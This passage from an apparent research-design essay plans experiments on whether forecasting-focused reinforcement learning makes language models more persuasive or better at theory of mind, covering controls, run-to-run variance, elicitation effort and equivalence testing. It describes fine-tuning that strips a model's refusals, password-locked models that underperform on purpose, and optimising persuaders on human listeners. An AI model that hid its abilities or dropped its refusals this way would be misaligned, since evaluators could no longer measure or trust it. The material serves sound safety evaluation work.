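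Comparing copies with equal scores on general reasoning is also an unreliable way to rule out reasoning as the source of a difference in theory of mind, because training changes the reasoning score. Suppose a reasoning test rewards both real reasoning and familiarity with its answer format, and each point of real reasoning adds one point to theory of mind. After a short run, the mathematics copy gains 4 points on the reasoning test, all from the format. The forecasting copy, which practised a different format, also gains 4 points, 1 from the format and 3 from real reasoning. The two copies match on the reasoning test, but the forecasting copy scores 3 points higher on theory of mind. An experimenter would mistake this difference for specific transfer, although it comes entirely from general reasoning.

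The comparison can also miss part of the real transfer. If the reasoning test includes questions about people's motives, a forecasting copy that has learned about people will score higher on it. The experimenter will then match it with a mathematics copy that is better than it at general reasoning.

Distance from the starting model and forecasting gain are also results of training, so matching on them has the same problem. If the named-people copy needs twice as many updates to improve its forecasts by 0.03, matching on that gain gives it twice as many updates in which to change in other ways. The experimenter fixes the questions, the number of updates and the length of the answers in advance, so the main comparison should use those. Comparisons at equal reasoning scores, distances or forecasting gains are useful as secondary checks. If they agree in direction with the main result, that result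 is unlikely to depend on how the copies were matched.

### Dose, repeated runs and model size

Saving and testing each copy at several points, such as after 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,300 updates, shows when its social scores change. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, most rewards produced large gains within 50 updates, and most raised the use of code to about 90 per cent within 15. If theory-of-mind scores jump that early and then stay level while forecasts keep improving, the copy has probably adopted a useful habit or format. Scores that keep rising as forecasts improve would fit transfer better.

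Later checkpoints can also help distinguish explanations that look alike early in training. With correct rewards, Shao and colleagues' model used code more often at first, then less as it got better at reasoning in ordinary language, but with random rewards its code use stayed high. A single late checkpoint can hide earlier gains. One of Chen and colleagues' unclipped runs improved from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 updates, then collapsed around update 150.

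Four copies of the model could train for the same number of updates on different mixes of questions. Questions about named people would make up 0, 33, 67 and 100 per cent of the four sets, and questions about physical events would make up the rest. If forecasting people's decisions improves theory of mind, theory-of-mind scores should rise steadily with the share of questions about people. Varying this share is a cleaner test than varying training time, because longer training changes many things at once.

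Every important arm also needs several runs with different random seeds, which change the order of the questions and the words the model samples. Testing one trained model on more questions measures that model more precisely, but doesn't show how another run of the same training would turn out. If theory-of-mind scores have a standard deviation of s between runs, the difference between two arms with k runs each has a standard error of s√(2/k) from variation between runs alone. If s is 3 points, this standard error is 4.2 points with one run per arm and 1.9 with five. Chen and colleagues averaged six runs for some of their comparisons, and Stojanovski and colleagues used three.

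Shao and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions from Qwen models alone, and every theory-of-mind training result in the comparison of Lu, Sarangi and Zhong's teams came from a Qwen model. The experiment should include a second model family and at least two sizes of one family, such as Qwen3 with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Chandak and colleagues' training also works on Llama and Gemma models. Llama-3.1-8B gained about 25 percentage points in accuracy, partly because it started low and had no earlier RL training. During forecasting RL, such a model may learn basic reasoning habits that Qwen3 already has. Its scores on social tests could then rise more than Qwen3's for reasons unrelated to forecasting, so the mathematics control is especially important for it.

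### Training social skills first

The reverse arm trains a copy on social tasks and then tests its forecasting. It requires little extra training, because the positive controls already include copies trained on theory of mind. A copy trained to negotiate would also be useful, since predicting the other side's next move is similar to forecasting.

If forecasting and theory of mind depend on a shared understanding of individuals, the social copies should improve more on questions about named people than on questions about storms. Equal improvement on both would suggest that their general reasoning got better. The experimenter should rescale all the copies' probabilities before comparing them, because training on multiple-choice stories may have just made a copy overconfident.

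A positive result would make transfer from forecasting to social skills more plausible, but a negative one would be weak evidence against it. Transfer often works in only one direction, as it did between job interviews and scheduling in Hua and colleagues' experiments. Understanding people better might also do little to improve forecasts if base rates and news already account for most of a forecast's accuracy.

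### A first study with released models

A researcher could start without training anything, because the weights of OpenForecaster-8B and Qwen3-8B, the model it was trained from, are both public, and either model runs on a single graphics processor. The first step would be to confirm that OpenForecaster still forecasts better than Qwen3-8B on events that are not in either model's training data. For this test, *Forecast-Dojo* has 230 evaluation events that opened and closed from March through May 2026. The researcher should supply relevant articles, since OpenForecaster was not trained to search for them.

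The researcher would then run both models on the automated social tests: speaker certainty, the belief stories, MindGames with the bot, and MASK. Both models should get the same prompts and a token limit high enough for them to reason, and each should answer every question several times. About 1,000 conversations with human listeners would also test persuasion. The researcher can also train a few copies of Qwen3-8B on ToMATO as positive controls. Chandak and colleagues' supervised training of the same model took about 40 H100 GPU-hours, compared with about 1,000 for their final RL run.

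This study would measure total uplift for one model. A clear gain in persuasion would matter whatever its cause, because anyone can download OpenForecaster. If neither theory of mind nor persuasion changed, and the positive controls showed that the tests could detect small gains, forecasting RL at this scale would look fairly harmless.

The study couldn't show whether forecasting caused a gain, because OpenForecaster has no matched copy trained on mathematics or shuffled outcomes. It also has only one final run, so a difference of a few points might not appear if someone repeated the training. Its questions mix decisions, crowds and physical events, so the study couldn't compare the effects of training on each kind. A finding of no change would be only weak evidence about larger models or models that learn to search for evidence. Chandak and colleagues say they have released all their models.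 If that includes the Llama and Gemma versions, testing them would at least show whether the result is specific to Qwen.

The full experiment would take more compute, but not a prohibitive amount. Six RL arms (true outcomes, shuffled outcomes, mathematics and the three content sets) with five runs each would take about 30,000 H100 hours at OpenForecaster's scale, compared with roughly 20,000 for all of Chandak and colleagues' experiments. One pass through 10,000 questions would take about 37 H100 hours per run, or 1,100 for all 30 runs, if compute is proportional to the number of questions. Since social learning may come late in training, limited compute is probably best spent on many short runs of every arm, plus a few long runs of the forecasting and mathematics arms.

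## Elicitation: how much effort to spend drawing out ability

Comparing a forecasting-trained model with its starting model on the same short instruction can mislead in either direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both must persuade people to support a new bus lane. The starting model shifts listeners' agreement by 8 points out of 100. The trained model was trained to write answers that end in a probability, so it sends two hedged sentences and shifts agreement by 5. When a longer prompt asks for full replies with evidence, the starting model shifts agreement by 10 points and the trained model by 12, so a test with only the short instruction would have missed the trained model's greater ability.

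Training can also seem to create an ability that the starting model already had. In Sarangi and Salam's experiment, a gain of about 16 points shrank to about 3 once the starting model was prompted to reason step by step.

The behaviour a model learns as an assistant can also hide its ability. Hua and colleagues found that leading commercial models gave up contested positions in negotiations after little resistance, which they attribute to training that favours openness and agreement. Forecasting RL could weaken this tendency just by moving a model away from its assistant training. The model would then score higher on negotiation without understanding the other side any better.

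### What changes a persuasion score

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the study that Stafford discusses, gives the best estimates of how much elicitation matters for persuasion. It reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. As in the later study of canvassers and debaters, participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

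| Change | Extra shift in attitudes (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | +2.9 to +3.6 |
| Ten times more pretraining compute | +1.8 |
| A newer release of GPT-4o | +3.5 |
| Selecting the best of at least 12 replies, open models | +2.3 |
| Selecting the best of at least 12 replies, commercial models | +0.6 |
| Imitating successful conversations | +0.3 (not significant) |
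| A prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Information about the listener | +0.4 |

The compute estimate comes from models that the researchers gave the same conversational training. Among models whose developers had each done this later training differently, size had no reliable effect on persuasiveness. The August 2024 and March 2025 releases of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, so the 3.5-point difference between them probably came from later training. Such training can evidently change persuasiveness a lot, which is a reason to take possible side effects of forecasting RL seriously.

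The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a listener's view would move. At each turn the persuader wrote at least 12 replies, and the listener saw the one predicted to move their view most. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had almost no effect on their persuasiveness.

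The researchers also compared eight prompts. The one asking for facts and evidence worked best, with an effect 2.3 points larger than that of "Be as persuasive as you can". Prompts for moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views first) did worse than that basic instruction.

These differences are large compared with the transfer an experimenter hopes to detect. The best prompt's advantage of 2.3 points exceeds the 1.4 points that separated elite debaters from professional canvassers in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 comparison of AI with expert persuaders. If forecasting RL adds one point, a prompt that suits the control copy better could easily reverse the result.

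Personal information has a small effect, which is a problem for any test that compares conversations with and without a profile of the listener. No method of personalisation in the 2025 study added more than a point, and even with a very large sample, the 95 per cent interval for the average was 0.2 to 0.6 points. An experiment with 1,000 conversations could not detect a modest change in an effect this small.

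Elicitation can also change how truthful a model is. When the newer GPT-4o was prompted to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other prompts. The extra false claims probably didn't make it more persuasive, since telling another model to fabricate information increased its false claims but not its persuasiveness. An experimenter should therefore check whether claims are accurate at every level of elicitation.

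### Why one good prompt is not enough

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) shows why giving every copy the prompt that worked best in earlier research can fail. Its experiments, on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants, compared the facts-and-evidence prompt from that research with a plain instruction to persuade. The table gives the percentage-point increase in the share of people on the chatbot's side in the second experiment.

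| Model | Plain prompt | Facts-and-evidence prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain prompt but the least persuasive with the other prompt. These estimates are uncertain, with standard errors of 2 to 5 points, but GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop in the first experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7, with standard errors of about 1 point.

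Two copies of one model should respond to prompts more similarly than GPT-5 and Claude do, but forecasting RL could change which prompt works best, particularly if it makes the trained copy hedge. When Chen and colleagues had a language model rate the conversations, those with more hedging and discussion of trade-offs had persuaded people less. This is a correlation, and a model may hedge more because its listener is resisting, but it suggests that a forecasting-trained copy might need an explicit instruction to argue for one side.

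### An effort ladder

A fairer comparison tests every training arm, including the untouched model and the controls, at four levels of effort.

| Level of effort | What every arm gets | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | The same short instruction | What ordinary users would see |
| Optimised prompt | An equally long search for its own best prompt | Whether a gap came from style or habit |
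| Best-of-n selection | n attempts at each reply, with a selector choosing one | Whether the model can write better replies than it usually does |
| Brief fine-tuning | The same examples of one social task | How easily the model acquires the skill |

For the optimised prompt, every arm can start from the same 20 candidates, including the eight from the 2025 persuasion study, and go through the same number of revisions. The person revising the prompts shouldn't know which arm is which. Picking the highest-scoring prompt also tends to overstate how good that prompt is. If all 20 are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of 1 point, the top scorer will look about 1.9 points better than average by luck. So the researcher should choose prompts using one set of issues and listeners, then measure the chosen prompts' effect on another set.

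Testing 20 prompts on people for every arm would be expensive, so most of the screening will have to use simulated listeners. This biases the search toward whatever sways the simulator. A prompt search using the MindGames bot, which ignores rhetoric, would miss most of what makes o3 persuasive. The two or three best prompts for each arm should be tested on a small group of people before the final choice.

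Best-of-n selection depends on how varied a model's replies are. Suppose their true persuasiveness follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s, and the selector's predictions have a correlation of r with it. The expected gain from selection is

r × s × mₙ,

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.63 for n = 12. With r = 0.5 and s = 2 points, selection adds 1.6 points. If forecasting RL made the replies half as varied, it would add only 0.8, even if the average reply were as good as before. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that more consistent replies may explain why selection helped commercial models less.

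Using one selector for all the arms tests which copy can write better replies, while having each copy choose from the same 12 replies tests which copy better predicts what will persuade. The second test is close to forecasting, so a gain might appear there before it appears in the copy's own writing.

### Learning speed as an outcome

If a copy trained with forecasting RL gains knowledge of people that it can't yet use in conversation, it should need fewer examples than a control copy to learn a social task.

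The hidden condition of MindGames, played with the bot, is a suitable task. Moore and colleagues generate its games with a program, so new ones are easy to produce, and they wrote five scenarios, so the researcher can train on three and test on the other two. A program can also write the example games, because the winning disclosures follow from the bot's answers about its information and preferences. Learning from examples is a better start than RL here, because a copy that wins only 6 per cent of its games would rarely earn a reward to learn from.

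In this invented example, a forecasting copy and a mathematics copy learn from the same games.

| Example games | Forecasting copy: games won (%) | Mathematics copy: games won (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 100 | 18 | 9 |
| 200 | 30 | 13 |
| 400 | 38 | 20 |
| 800 | 43 | 30 |
| 3,200 | 46 | 46 |

The forecasting copy wins 30 per cent of its games after 200 fine-tuning examples, while the mathematics copy needs 800. Testing only before fine-tuning or only after 3,200 examples would show no difference between them. The difference matters for safety because someone with little data who wanted a manipulative model would do much better with the forecasting copy.

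The forecasting copy might learn a social task faster only because it adapts faster to any new task, or because the training settings happen to suit it. To check, the researcher can also fine-tune both copies on an unfamiliar puzzle from *Reasoning Gym*. If the forecasting copy learns the puzzle four times faster too, its advantage is not specific to social tasks. Each arm needs several fine-tuning runs, because the point at which a noisy score first reaches 30 per cent can vary a lot.

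The researcher should fix the target score in advance, because the ratio depends on it. At a target of 46 per cent, the two copies in the example would tie. If a copy never reaches the target, its result is "more than 3,200 examples". Excluding that run would make its arm look faster than it is.

It is hard to choose the right amount of fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues trained one model to match the responses of copies that had each specialised in one negotiation setting, and it recovered 92.6 per cent of the specialists' average advantage in 60 updates. If fine-tuning worked that quickly here, both arms could master the task before the first measurement. In the 2025 study, however, training models to imitate thousands of persuasive conversations barely helped them. A trial run on the starting model would show where the learning curve rises, so the researcher could take most of the measurements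 there.

### How much effort is enough

METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, offers a practical standard in an evaluation protocol. A team has not done enough elicitation if another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's score. METR designed the whole protocol to be feasible for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month, which is far beyond most academic budgets.

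METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines help direct a smaller budget by dividing failures into three kinds. Spurious failures are easy to fix and are weak evidence about ability, real failures have no obvious fix, and trade-offs are failures where a fix for one task may cause trouble on another. Spurious failures include refusals, formatting errors and misjudging how much to write. They tend to recur in the same direction, and an attentive person without special expertise can spot them. If a forecasting-trained copy answers every persuasion task in two sentences, that failure is spurious, and the researcher should fix it before comparing scores. But METR counts poor reasoning about probabilities as a real failure. Forecasting RL is meant to improve that reasoning, so correcting it by hand in the control copies would remove part of the effect under study.

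METR recommends fixing problems on development tasks until the evaluator has dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important ones if new types keep appearing. Evaluators then run separate test tasks, and may still fix spurious failures and rerun those tasks. A persuasion study can't rerun a conversation with the same person, who has already heard the argument, so its researchers must find spurious failures in a pilot.

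The guidelines also have a different purpose from a transfer experiment. They are meant to avoid underestimating one dangerous model, and METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* accepts that treating a real failure as spurious may overestimate ability. In a comparison between arms, repairing one copy's failures more generously than the other's creates a false difference, so whoever classifies the failures should not know which arm produced each transcript. METR also calls its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation by this method when it wrote the guide.

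One check METR mentions uses a "password-locked" model, which is trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. A researcher could train a copy to negotiate poorly without the password, then measure how much of its ability each level of elicitation effort recovers without it. If even fine-tuning recovers little, a low score for the forecasting copy is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

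When OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They used RL to stop the model refusing requests and to improve its skills in biology and hacking. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the tuned model did better than human experts.

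In hacking, the same approach improved performance little. The model hadn't been refusing those tasks, browsing rarely helped, and the gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. Imitating a stronger model's solutions and choosing among several attempts at each step added no more than four points. These results may not apply to models trained with less RL, since gpt-oss had already had a great deal. Extra effort helped most where something specific was holding the model back. For a forecasting-trained copy, the likely obstacles are short replies and hedging, which a prompt may be enough to fix.

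A transfer experiment can copy how Wallace and colleagues separated their data. They trained on 264 easier hacking challenges, used a different benchmark to decide when to stop, and saved the professional challenges for the final test. But they didn't tune the other companies' models, so they underestimated those models' worst-case abilities. That was tolerable because their main question was how dangerous gpt-oss might become, but a transfer experiment needs to put equal effort into drawing out the abilities of the trained model and the model it is compared with.

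Before testing begins, the researcher should write down a budget for every arm, covering the number of prompts, attempts per reply, fine-tuning examples, computing time and staff hours. An arm should still get the full search if its first prompt works well and it therefore uses less than its share of staff time. More effort is worthwhile if the gap between arms on the development tasks is still changing from one level of effort to the next. A stable gap can be informative even if another team could raise both scores.

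Testing two arms on people at the first three levels, with 500 conversations each, would cost about £8,400 in listeners' pay at the rates in the 2026 study. The researcher should publish the results for every level, including the fine-tuning curve, because reporting only the largest gap among the four levels would make a chance difference look like transfer. Readers also need the prompts and budgets. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of whether academic AI evaluation papers give enough information to put their claims in context, cites METR's finding that differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain agentic tasks.

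### The ethics of building a persuader for a test

This kind of testing can create the persuasive model it is meant to warn about. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg says that fine-tuning can make very small, widely available models as persuasive as massive commercial ones. OpenForecaster-8B is about that size, so if a persuasive version were stolen or published, it would be cheap to run.

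The argument for fine-tuning a model on real political persuasion despite the risk is that others can do the same to any model whose weights are public, whether or not its developer has tested the result. But less risky methods can provide most of the information. Optimised prompts and best-of-n selection leave the persuader's weights unchanged, although a selector trained on human reactions is itself a persuasion tool and needs the same protection as a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning on MindGames with the bot teaches a model to ask questions and withhold inconvenient facts, which could be misused, but it gives no practice in emotional appeals. Fine-tuning on real political persuasion should happen only if these tests leave an important question unanswered.

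Listeners also need protection, because the influence may last. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. Review boards at Oxford, MIT and the UK AI Security Institute approved that study, and participants gave informed consent and received a debrief. In a transfer experiment, the debrief should also correct the false claims each listener heard, because more persuasive versions of the model are likely to make false claims more often. Assigning each side of an issue to half of the conversations would keep the study from pushing participants in one political direction.

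Unreleased weights limit how well researchers can run the experiment and how well others can check it. Outsiders can usually try different prompts on a closed model and choose among its replies, but they can fine-tune it only with the developer's permission. Wallace and colleagues had good reason to withhold their tuned weights and describe their methods only in general terms, but as a result other teams cannot find out whether they could do better. In a forecasting experiment, the researchers could publish the forecasting and control copies, keep any copy tuned for persuasion private, and let a second team work on the private copy using the researchers' computers.

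## Which results would show that the abilities separate

Once every arm has had the same elicitation effort, the experimenter has an average score S for each arm on each social test. Two differences matter:

total uplift = S(forecasting arm) − S(start)

specific transfer = S(forecasting arm) − S(matched control).

Total uplift helps assess risk, and specific transfer helps determine whether forecasting itself caused the uplift. Total uplift minus specific transfer equals S(matched control) − S(start), so the two measures differ whenever the control training changes S.

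The results would show that the abilities separate if the total effect of training is to improve forecasting by more than some useful minimum, and persuasion and theory of mind by less than the equivalence margin, the largest change that would still count as negligible. The forecasting gain should be measured against the starting model with its probabilities rescaled, so that better calibration alone doesn't count as a success.

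### The ratio of social gain to forecasting gain

Dividing the social gain by the forecasting gain seems a natural way to compare training methods. If a method adds 1 point of persuasion and improves the Brier score by 0.05, it adds 0.2 points of persuasion for each 0.01 improvement in Brier score. A developer who wants better forecasting with little added persuasion might prefer it to a method that adds 0.5.

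The ratio of persuasion gain to forecasting gain is hard to estimate when the forecasting gain is small. Suppose the persuasion gain is 1 point with a standard error of 0.7, the forecasting gain has a standard error of 0.008, and the errors are independent. If the forecasting gain is 0.05, Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate intervals for ratios, gives a 95 per cent interval from −0.08 to 0.52 persuasion points per 0.01 of forecasting gain. If the forecasting gain is 0.01, the interval includes every possible value. *Ratios* (2007) explains that this method's limits become unbounded when the denominator is not significantly different from zero. Other methods may give a bounded interval, but *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) cites proofs that any method that always gives bounded intervals can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level.

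A low ratio of persuasion gain to forecasting gain can also hide a large risk, because a method that adds 5 points of persuasion can still have a low ratio if it improves forecasts enough. Studies should therefore report the two gains separately and add the ratio only for methods whose forecasting gain is clearly above zero.

### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

A null result can easily mislead, as a recent persuasion experiment shows. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B first on conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing requests to persuade, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one had changed minds more than the other. Attitudes moved by an average of 0.178 on the study's scale among about 175 people who read texts from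 the model after the second stage, and by 0.185 among about as many who read texts from the model after the third. The difference was not significant (p = 0.807), and the researchers conclude in their abstract that the last stage "provided no additional benefit".

The published averages and standard deviations give a 90 per cent interval of about −0.04 to 0.05 for that difference. The second stage had added 0.076, so the data are compatible with a third stage that added about two-thirds as much as the second, and also with one that did some harm. Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that a claim of no benefit would need an equivalence test or a similar method.

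Researchers often treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Altman and Bland (1995) objected to this in a short note titled *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result. The same mistake occurs in AI research. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none came with a numerical margin set in advance.

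A standard test starts by assuming that there is no difference between the arms. In an equivalence test, the experimenter chooses a margin m and starts by assuming that the true difference is at least that large. The experimenter then tests two hypotheses, that the difference is +m or more and that it is −m or less. If the experimenter can reject both at the 5 per cent level, they can treat the arms as equivalent. This is the same as checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m.

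For two groups of listeners, Lakens gives an approximate formula for the number needed in each:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / m².

Here σ is the standard deviation of attitude change between listeners. z₁ is 1.645 for tests at 5 per cent, and z₂ is 1.282 for an 80 per cent chance of success when there is no true difference. With an illustrative σ of 25 points and a margin of 2 points, n is about 2,700 people per arm. A margin of 1 point needs about 10,700 per arm, because halving the margin quadruples the sample. At the earlier rate of £2.80 per conversation, paying the listeners in both arms would cost about £15,000 in total for the 2-point margin and £60,000 for the 1-point margin.

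With 2,700 people per arm, the 90 per cent interval extends 1.1 points either side of the observed difference. An observed rise of 0.3 points would pass the test, since the interval runs from −0.8 to 1.4. A rise of 3 points would fail it and differ significantly from zero. A difference can also be real and still fall within the margin. In *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on Korean and English versions of puzzles, four models showed detectable gaps of at most 4.8 points, inside a margin of 10. A small sample may give an inconclusive result, with an interval that includes both zero and the margin.

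The 80 per cent figure is also optimistic, because it holds only if training changes nothing. If the copy's true uplift were 1 point, which is inside the 2-point margin, an experiment with 2,700 people per arm would pass only 43 per cent of the time.

An experimenter concerned only about rises could drop the lower test, and would then need about 1,900 people per arm for a 2-point margin. But the two-sided test is safer, because a large fall in persuasion would suggest that training had damaged the copy's ability to converse or that elicitation had failed. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) sets a stricter standard of 95 per cent intervals, which would raise the two-sided test's requirement to about 3,300 people per arm.

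Automated tests need smaller samples because both copies can answer the same questions. The number of questions needed then depends on how often exactly one copy is right. Across the 1,707 comparisons in Singh's collection, this pairing reduced that number to about a quarter of what independent samples would require. Average scores can also hide differences between models. In 145 of the comparisons, the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. An unchanged theory-of-mind score could likewise hide gains on true-belief stories and losses on false-belief ones.

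### Why more listeners cannot replace more training runs

All these calculations treat an arm as a single model. But a claim about forecasting RL covers every model that the same training might produce, and repeated runs can differ a lot. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports three RL runs with the same reward, in which the measured effects were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each effect was statistically significant given the variation within its own run. A researcher with only one of those models could have confidently reported either a positive or a negative effect, depending on the run.

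Some studies find much more variation between runs than others. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), most standard deviations between runs were one to three points on tests of mathematics, science and other subjects. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found less variation in models trained to write code, at most about half a point for a model with 32 billion weights and up to one point for a smaller one. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three runs of one method scored 74.9, 31.1 and 68.8 per cent on the same mathematics test.

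None of these figures is about persuasion, and the variation between runs on one measure does not reliably predict the variation on another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated its training with three random seeds. Accuracy varied enough to invalidate five conclusions already written down, while the language and length of the model's reasoning hardly changed. The experimenter should therefore estimate the variation between runs separately for each social test.

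If s is the standard deviation between runs, k the number of runs per arm and n the number of listeners per arm, specific transfer has a squared standard error of

2(s²/k + σ²/n).

Adding listeners shrinks only the second term. If s is 1 point and each arm has one run, the 90 per cent interval would extend 2.3 points either side of the estimate even with unlimited listeners, so no result could pass a 2-point equivalence test. The table gives the number of listeners needed for an 80 per cent chance of passing when there is no true difference.

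| Runs per arm | Listeners needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | No number is enough |
| 5 | 18,600 |
| 10 | 4,700 |
| 20 | 3,400 |

These numbers hold only if the experimenter knows s. Estimating s from five runs adds uncertainty, which raises the number of runs needed. Measuring total uplift takes only half as many runs of the forecasting arm, because the starting model is fixed and doesn't vary between runs.

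For automated tests, the runs use nearly all the compute. If theory-of-mind scores vary between runs by 3 points, as in the earlier example, a 3-point margin requires at least 18 runs per arm. At 37 H100-hours per short run, two arms would take about 1,300 H100-hours, which is feasible.

A single training run can establish a very large effect, but not a small difference or the absence of one. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) trained each version of its model once, so it could not distinguish small differences from chance. But the collapse it reports occurred in every test case and every version, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

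### What each pattern of results would show

The table assumes that "flat" means a result that passed an equivalence test, and that each rise is larger than the margin.

| Result | Verdict | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No useful forecasting gain | No verdict on separability | Whether successful training would transfer |
| Forecasting up, social scores flat after full elicitation | Separated for this model, training and set of tests | Larger models and other training |
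| Equal rises in the forecasting and mathematics arms | Not separated, but forecasting is not the specific cause | Which shared feature of the training raised the scores |
| Rises only after questions about people | Not separated for those questions | Whether training on other questions gives useful forecasts |
| Rises in every content arm | Not separated, and the subject matter is probably not the cause | Whether reasoning, format or calibration is the cause |
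| Theory of mind up, persuasion flat | Persuasion separated, theory of mind not | Whether practice with listeners would turn the knowledge into persuasion |
| Scores flat, but faster learning of social tasks | Present ability separated, potential ability not | How much training a misuser would need |
| Positive control fails | No verdict from flat scores | Whether a better test would find a rise |
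| Interval includes zero and extends past the margin | No verdict | Whether more runs or listeners would settle it |

If training does not improve the model's forecasts, unchanged scores on persuasion and theory of mind do not show whether the abilities separate, because there was no new forecasting skill to transfer. A rise in persuasion would still matter to the developer, since it would mean that something else in the training, such as longer answers, had changed the model.

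If persuasion appears to rise equally in the forecasting and mathematics arms, a separate equivalence test on specific transfer is needed. If that test shows the arms are equivalent, forecasting RL adds no more persuasion than the mathematics training it might replace. Both would still produce a more persuasive model than the starting model.

To show that theory of mind improves more after training on questions about people than on questions about physical events, the experimenter has to test the difference between the two gains directly. Suppose the named-people copies gain 3 points on theory of mind and the physical-events copies gain 1.5, each with a standard error of 1.3. Only the 3-point gain is statistically significant. But the difference between the gains is 1.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.8 if the errors are independent, so the experiment hasn't shown that the type of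 question matters.

If the difference is real, it may offer a way to separate the abilities. A developer could train a model only on questions about storms and earthquakes, then test it on elections and court rulings. If those forecasts improved by a useful amount while its persuasion and theory-of-mind scores stayed flat, the model would have gained the forecasting ability most users want. If it improved only on storms and earthquakes, the abilities would still separate, but the result would be less valuable.

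After a rise in every content arm, the shuffled-outcome and mathematics arms can help to narrow down the cause.

If theory of mind scores rise but persuasion scores seem flat, the persuasion result must pass an equivalence test before the difference needs explaining. Persuasion scores are noisier, so a real gain is easier to miss.

Faster learning matters most when the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then fine-tune the model. If the developer keeps the weights private and controls who can fine-tune it, the model's current ability is a better guide to the risk.

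If the positive control fails, a flat score may mean only that the test is poor, but a clear rise would still be evidence of transfer. The same reasoning applies to clinical trials. A trial that lacks what the European Medicines Agency calls assay sensitivity, the ability to detect differences that exist, makes two treatments look more alike than they are. This increases the risk of falsely claiming that they are equivalent, but not of falsely claiming that one is better.

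### How large a change matters

A margin is easiest to justify when the meaning of a change that size is known. For back pain, *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a threshold of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, because patients start to report feeling slightly better at that point. Persuasion has no such agreed threshold. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) was designed to detect a 25 per cent cut in persuasion, and its authors say they "have no scientific justification for this number".

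Earlier persuasion studies can help set the margin. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated, pooling all their models, that ten times more pretraining compute adds 1.6 points of persuasion. Across their prompts, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A 2-point margin is too wide for a safety claim because it exceeds the 1.4-point gap between professional canvassers and elite debaters. A 1-point margin, which corresponds to about three extra claims per conversation, is easier to defend.

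Testing total uplift with this margin is also expensive. If s is 1 point, the test needs at least nine runs of the forecasting arm. With 20 runs, it needs about 18,700 listeners per arm, or roughly £105,000 in pay. Lakens suggests that researchers without a better standard can set the margin at the smallest effect they have the resources to test. The European Medicines Agency rejects this for drugs. If a feasible trial can't exclude a relevant difference, the agency wants the sponsor to say so instead of choosing an arbitrary margin that the trial can meet. The agency's rule is better for claims that a model is safe to release, because whether a 3-point rise is harmful doesn't depend on the researchers' budget.

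A wide margin can fail to rule out the effect that would support the rival explanation. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) declared two conditions equivalent within 5 per cent, which was also the smallest effect it would have counted as such support, and the paper acknowledges that its result is compatible with that effect. The choice of margin can also decide the verdict. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), five of ten pairs of models were equivalent under a strict margin, and all ten were equivalent under a margin 50 per cent wider. The experimenter should publish the full interval so that readers who disagree with the margin can apply their own.

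### Many tests and a plan written in advance

The more tests an experiment includes, the more likely it is that at least one will show a false rise or fall. With nine independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance is 37 per cent. Holm's correction controls this risk by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

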